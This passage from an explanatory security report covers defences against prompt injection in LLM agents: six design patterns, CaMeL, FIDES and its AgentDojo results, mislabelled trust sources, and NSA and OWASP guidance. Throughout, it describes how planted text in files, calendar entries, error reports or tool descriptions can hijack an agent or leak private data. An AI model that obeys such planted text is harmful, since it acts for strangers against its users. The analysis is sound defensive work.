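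### Treating all outside text as untrusted

A company could assume that any outside text may be hostile instead of trying to list every input. It can't rely on detectors to catch the hostile text. Maloyan and Namiot summarise tests by Nasr and others in which attackers adapted their text to six detection systems and got past them 78% to 93% of the time. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do once it has read outside text.

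*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that after an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
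| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Make the second model's answers wrong |
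| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and has other models process untrusted text | Change values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's prompt into a query, then removes the prompt | Influence the query |

The paper's case study of a file assistant treats filenames as text an attacker may control. If a user asks for all their tax documents, a naive agent might read a hostile file and run a command from it. A plan limited to finding and moving files would prevent that command, but the planted text could still make the agent find private files and move them to a shared drive. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and outputs only whether it concerns taxes. A hostile file can then end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect the other files.

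Coding agents lose much more. In the paper's safest design, a model without tools converts outside code and documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this list, so it gets no explanations or examples. A name that short might still be suggestive, like the parameter name that led Cursor's model to fill in a private key in Kosman's test.

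Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for one application, usually combining several of these patterns. This advice suits a booking assistant better than a coding agent, which people value because it can do almost anything on a computer.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

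CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager:

1. A planning model reads the request, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries formatted and emails the result to the manager.
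2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the calendar entries in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries. Its answer goes into another variable.
4. The software attaches tags to the values and carries them along as the program uses the values.
5. Before each tool call, a monitor reads the tags on the values in the call and decides whether to allow it.

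An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the program was complete before the software read the calendar. The instruction can still change the text the manager receives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, reaches the same conclusion about the dual LLM pattern, where an injection can't add a tool call but can produce a wrong answer that the program then uses.

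The paper also shows how private information can leak when tags follow values but not the decisions based on them. Suppose a program takes one of two actions depending on the second model's answer, and planted text makes that answer match a private yes-or-no fact. Anyone who can see which action the program took learns the fact, even though the program never sent it anywhere.

Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. The agent completed a much smaller share of tasks in Chang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the tasks.

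### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed FIDES to hide less from the planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both FIDES and CaMeL as versions of the dual LLM pattern that keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. The difference is that the FIDES planner works step by step and sees trusted results as they arrive:

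1. Each tool returns its data with labels. One label concerns who could have written the data and another who may read it. The simplest version of the first label has two values, trusted and untrusted.
2. FIDES shows the planning model any field that is at least as trusted as the current context. It stores the others in variables and shows only their names.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, for instance to forward an email.
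4. If the task requires reading the contents, the planning model can put a question to a second model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the labels of everything that model read.
5. The planning model can also open a variable. The text then enters its context, which counts as untrusted from that point on.
6. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. It might block a payment if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it, or block an email unless every recipient may read the contents.

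A policy can treat the parts of a call differently. It might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but let the body quote a web page. FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could make that answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it, so a policy might allow the planning model to act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the four simulated settings in AgentDojo. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs.

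| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks with or without FIDES's variables. Hiding text in variables mainly let the agent finish more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, compared with 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES. A stronger model narrowed the gap, with FIDES completing 68% of the travel tasks on OpenAI's o1 and 41% on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

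The results of zero successful attacks depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection. They had good reason to exclude cases in which the software blocked the harmful call but the benchmark still recorded a success. However, they also excluded attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. In a security analyst's summary or a code review, altered text may be all the attacker needs.

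FIDES works least well when the right action depends on untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have the agent open a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy blocks most of the actions that should follow. A developer who asks an agent to fix whatever an error report describes makes a similar request. FIDES could prevent the hijackings that Tenet demonstrated through Sentry, but it might also block many legitimate repairs or require a person to approve them.

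FIDES doesn't prevent an agent's decisions from leaking private information. Someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may be able to infer a little of it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would in effect forbid any tool call with publicly visible results once the agent had read something private.

### Both systems depend on correct labels

The tags and policy checks can't determine who wrote a text, so someone has to supply that information, and a wrong label can undo the protection. If the company in the example labelled everything from its error tracker as trusted, FIDES, working as designed, would show the planning model a stranger's message and allow the command suggested in it.

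The AgentDojo test avoided this difficulty because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also means that the result of zero applies to a system whose labels already covered every attack in the test. A company can't count on such coverage because it doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

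One of the FIDES banking examples shows how a label can fail without any planted instruction. The user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines, which it treated as untrusted, but showed the dates and amounts. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the amount was labeled as trusted. But a stranger who sends someone money chooses the amount, so in real use an outsider could influence such a decision with a number alone.

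FIDES also assumes that system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned calculator description would therefore enter the planning model's context unchecked. A stranger's commit subject would too, if FIDES ran inside a product that puts recent commits in the system prompt, as Claude Code does. A marker test could show where the commit subject appears before anyone relied on the labels.

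A company can reduce the harm from missing entries by treating every source as untrusted unless it is listed as trusted. The list might include the user's typed request, the company's own system prompt, the instruction file on the main branch and the fields its error tracker generates. Forgetting a harmful source would then have no effect, because its text would already count as untrusted, though forgetting a harmless one would limit what the agent can do. The company could concentrate its checks on the short list of trusted sources, where mistakes are still dangerous. Even the user's request needs some care, because people paste text from websites without reading all of it.

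### What NSA and OWASP ask for

NSA's guidance supports several parts of this approach. It recommends putting agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, treating each tool's or model's output as untrusted input to the next step, sandboxing tools, and using a proxy to limit outgoing connections. It also recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions and known security problems.

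NSA comes close to requiring an account of who could have written each input when it advises developers to block or restrict values passed between components if their source is unclear or a user may have supplied them. Developers can't apply this rule without knowing where each value came from, but the guidance doesn't ask them to record who can write to each source. It does recommend logging the exact parameters of every tool call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A team can use the hash to check that a stored result hasn't changed, but not to find out which words reached the model. To match spans of text with their sources, the team has to keep the text itself. That text may include passwords and customers' data, so the team has to protect the logs too.

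The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of security risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the version of 4 August 2026 ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* gives examples of how planted text can arrive, including issue titles, tool responses and lines saved in long-term memory. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which the company LatticeFlow adapts for testing in its *OWASP Agentic Top 10*. LatticeFlow's version includes a control that treats all natural-language input as untrusted, even the user's own text and messages from other agents. This covers inputs that a list of channels might miss, but a developer still has to decide whose request can authorise an action.

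OWASP has also begun to define what an agent should disclose about itself. Its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* calls for agents that people can inspect and trace, with points in the software where a safety policy can take effect. CaMeL and FIDES need such points to check a tool call before it runs.

The most relevant proposal is the Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), which OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes as an inventory of an agent's software packages, models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and connections to other agents and MCP servers. The inventory is meant to change whenever one of these appears, disappears or gains new capabilities, so a team could use those changes to decide when to repeat its marker tests.

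AgBOM is meant to show who authored each component, but it has no field for who can write the text a component returns. For an error tracker, it would name the company that makes the tracker but not the strangers who submit reports. A team could start from AgBOM and add possible writers and trust levels to each entry. The standard is unfinished. Of the three file formats OWASP plans to support, one has a working draft and the other two are marked "Help wanted".
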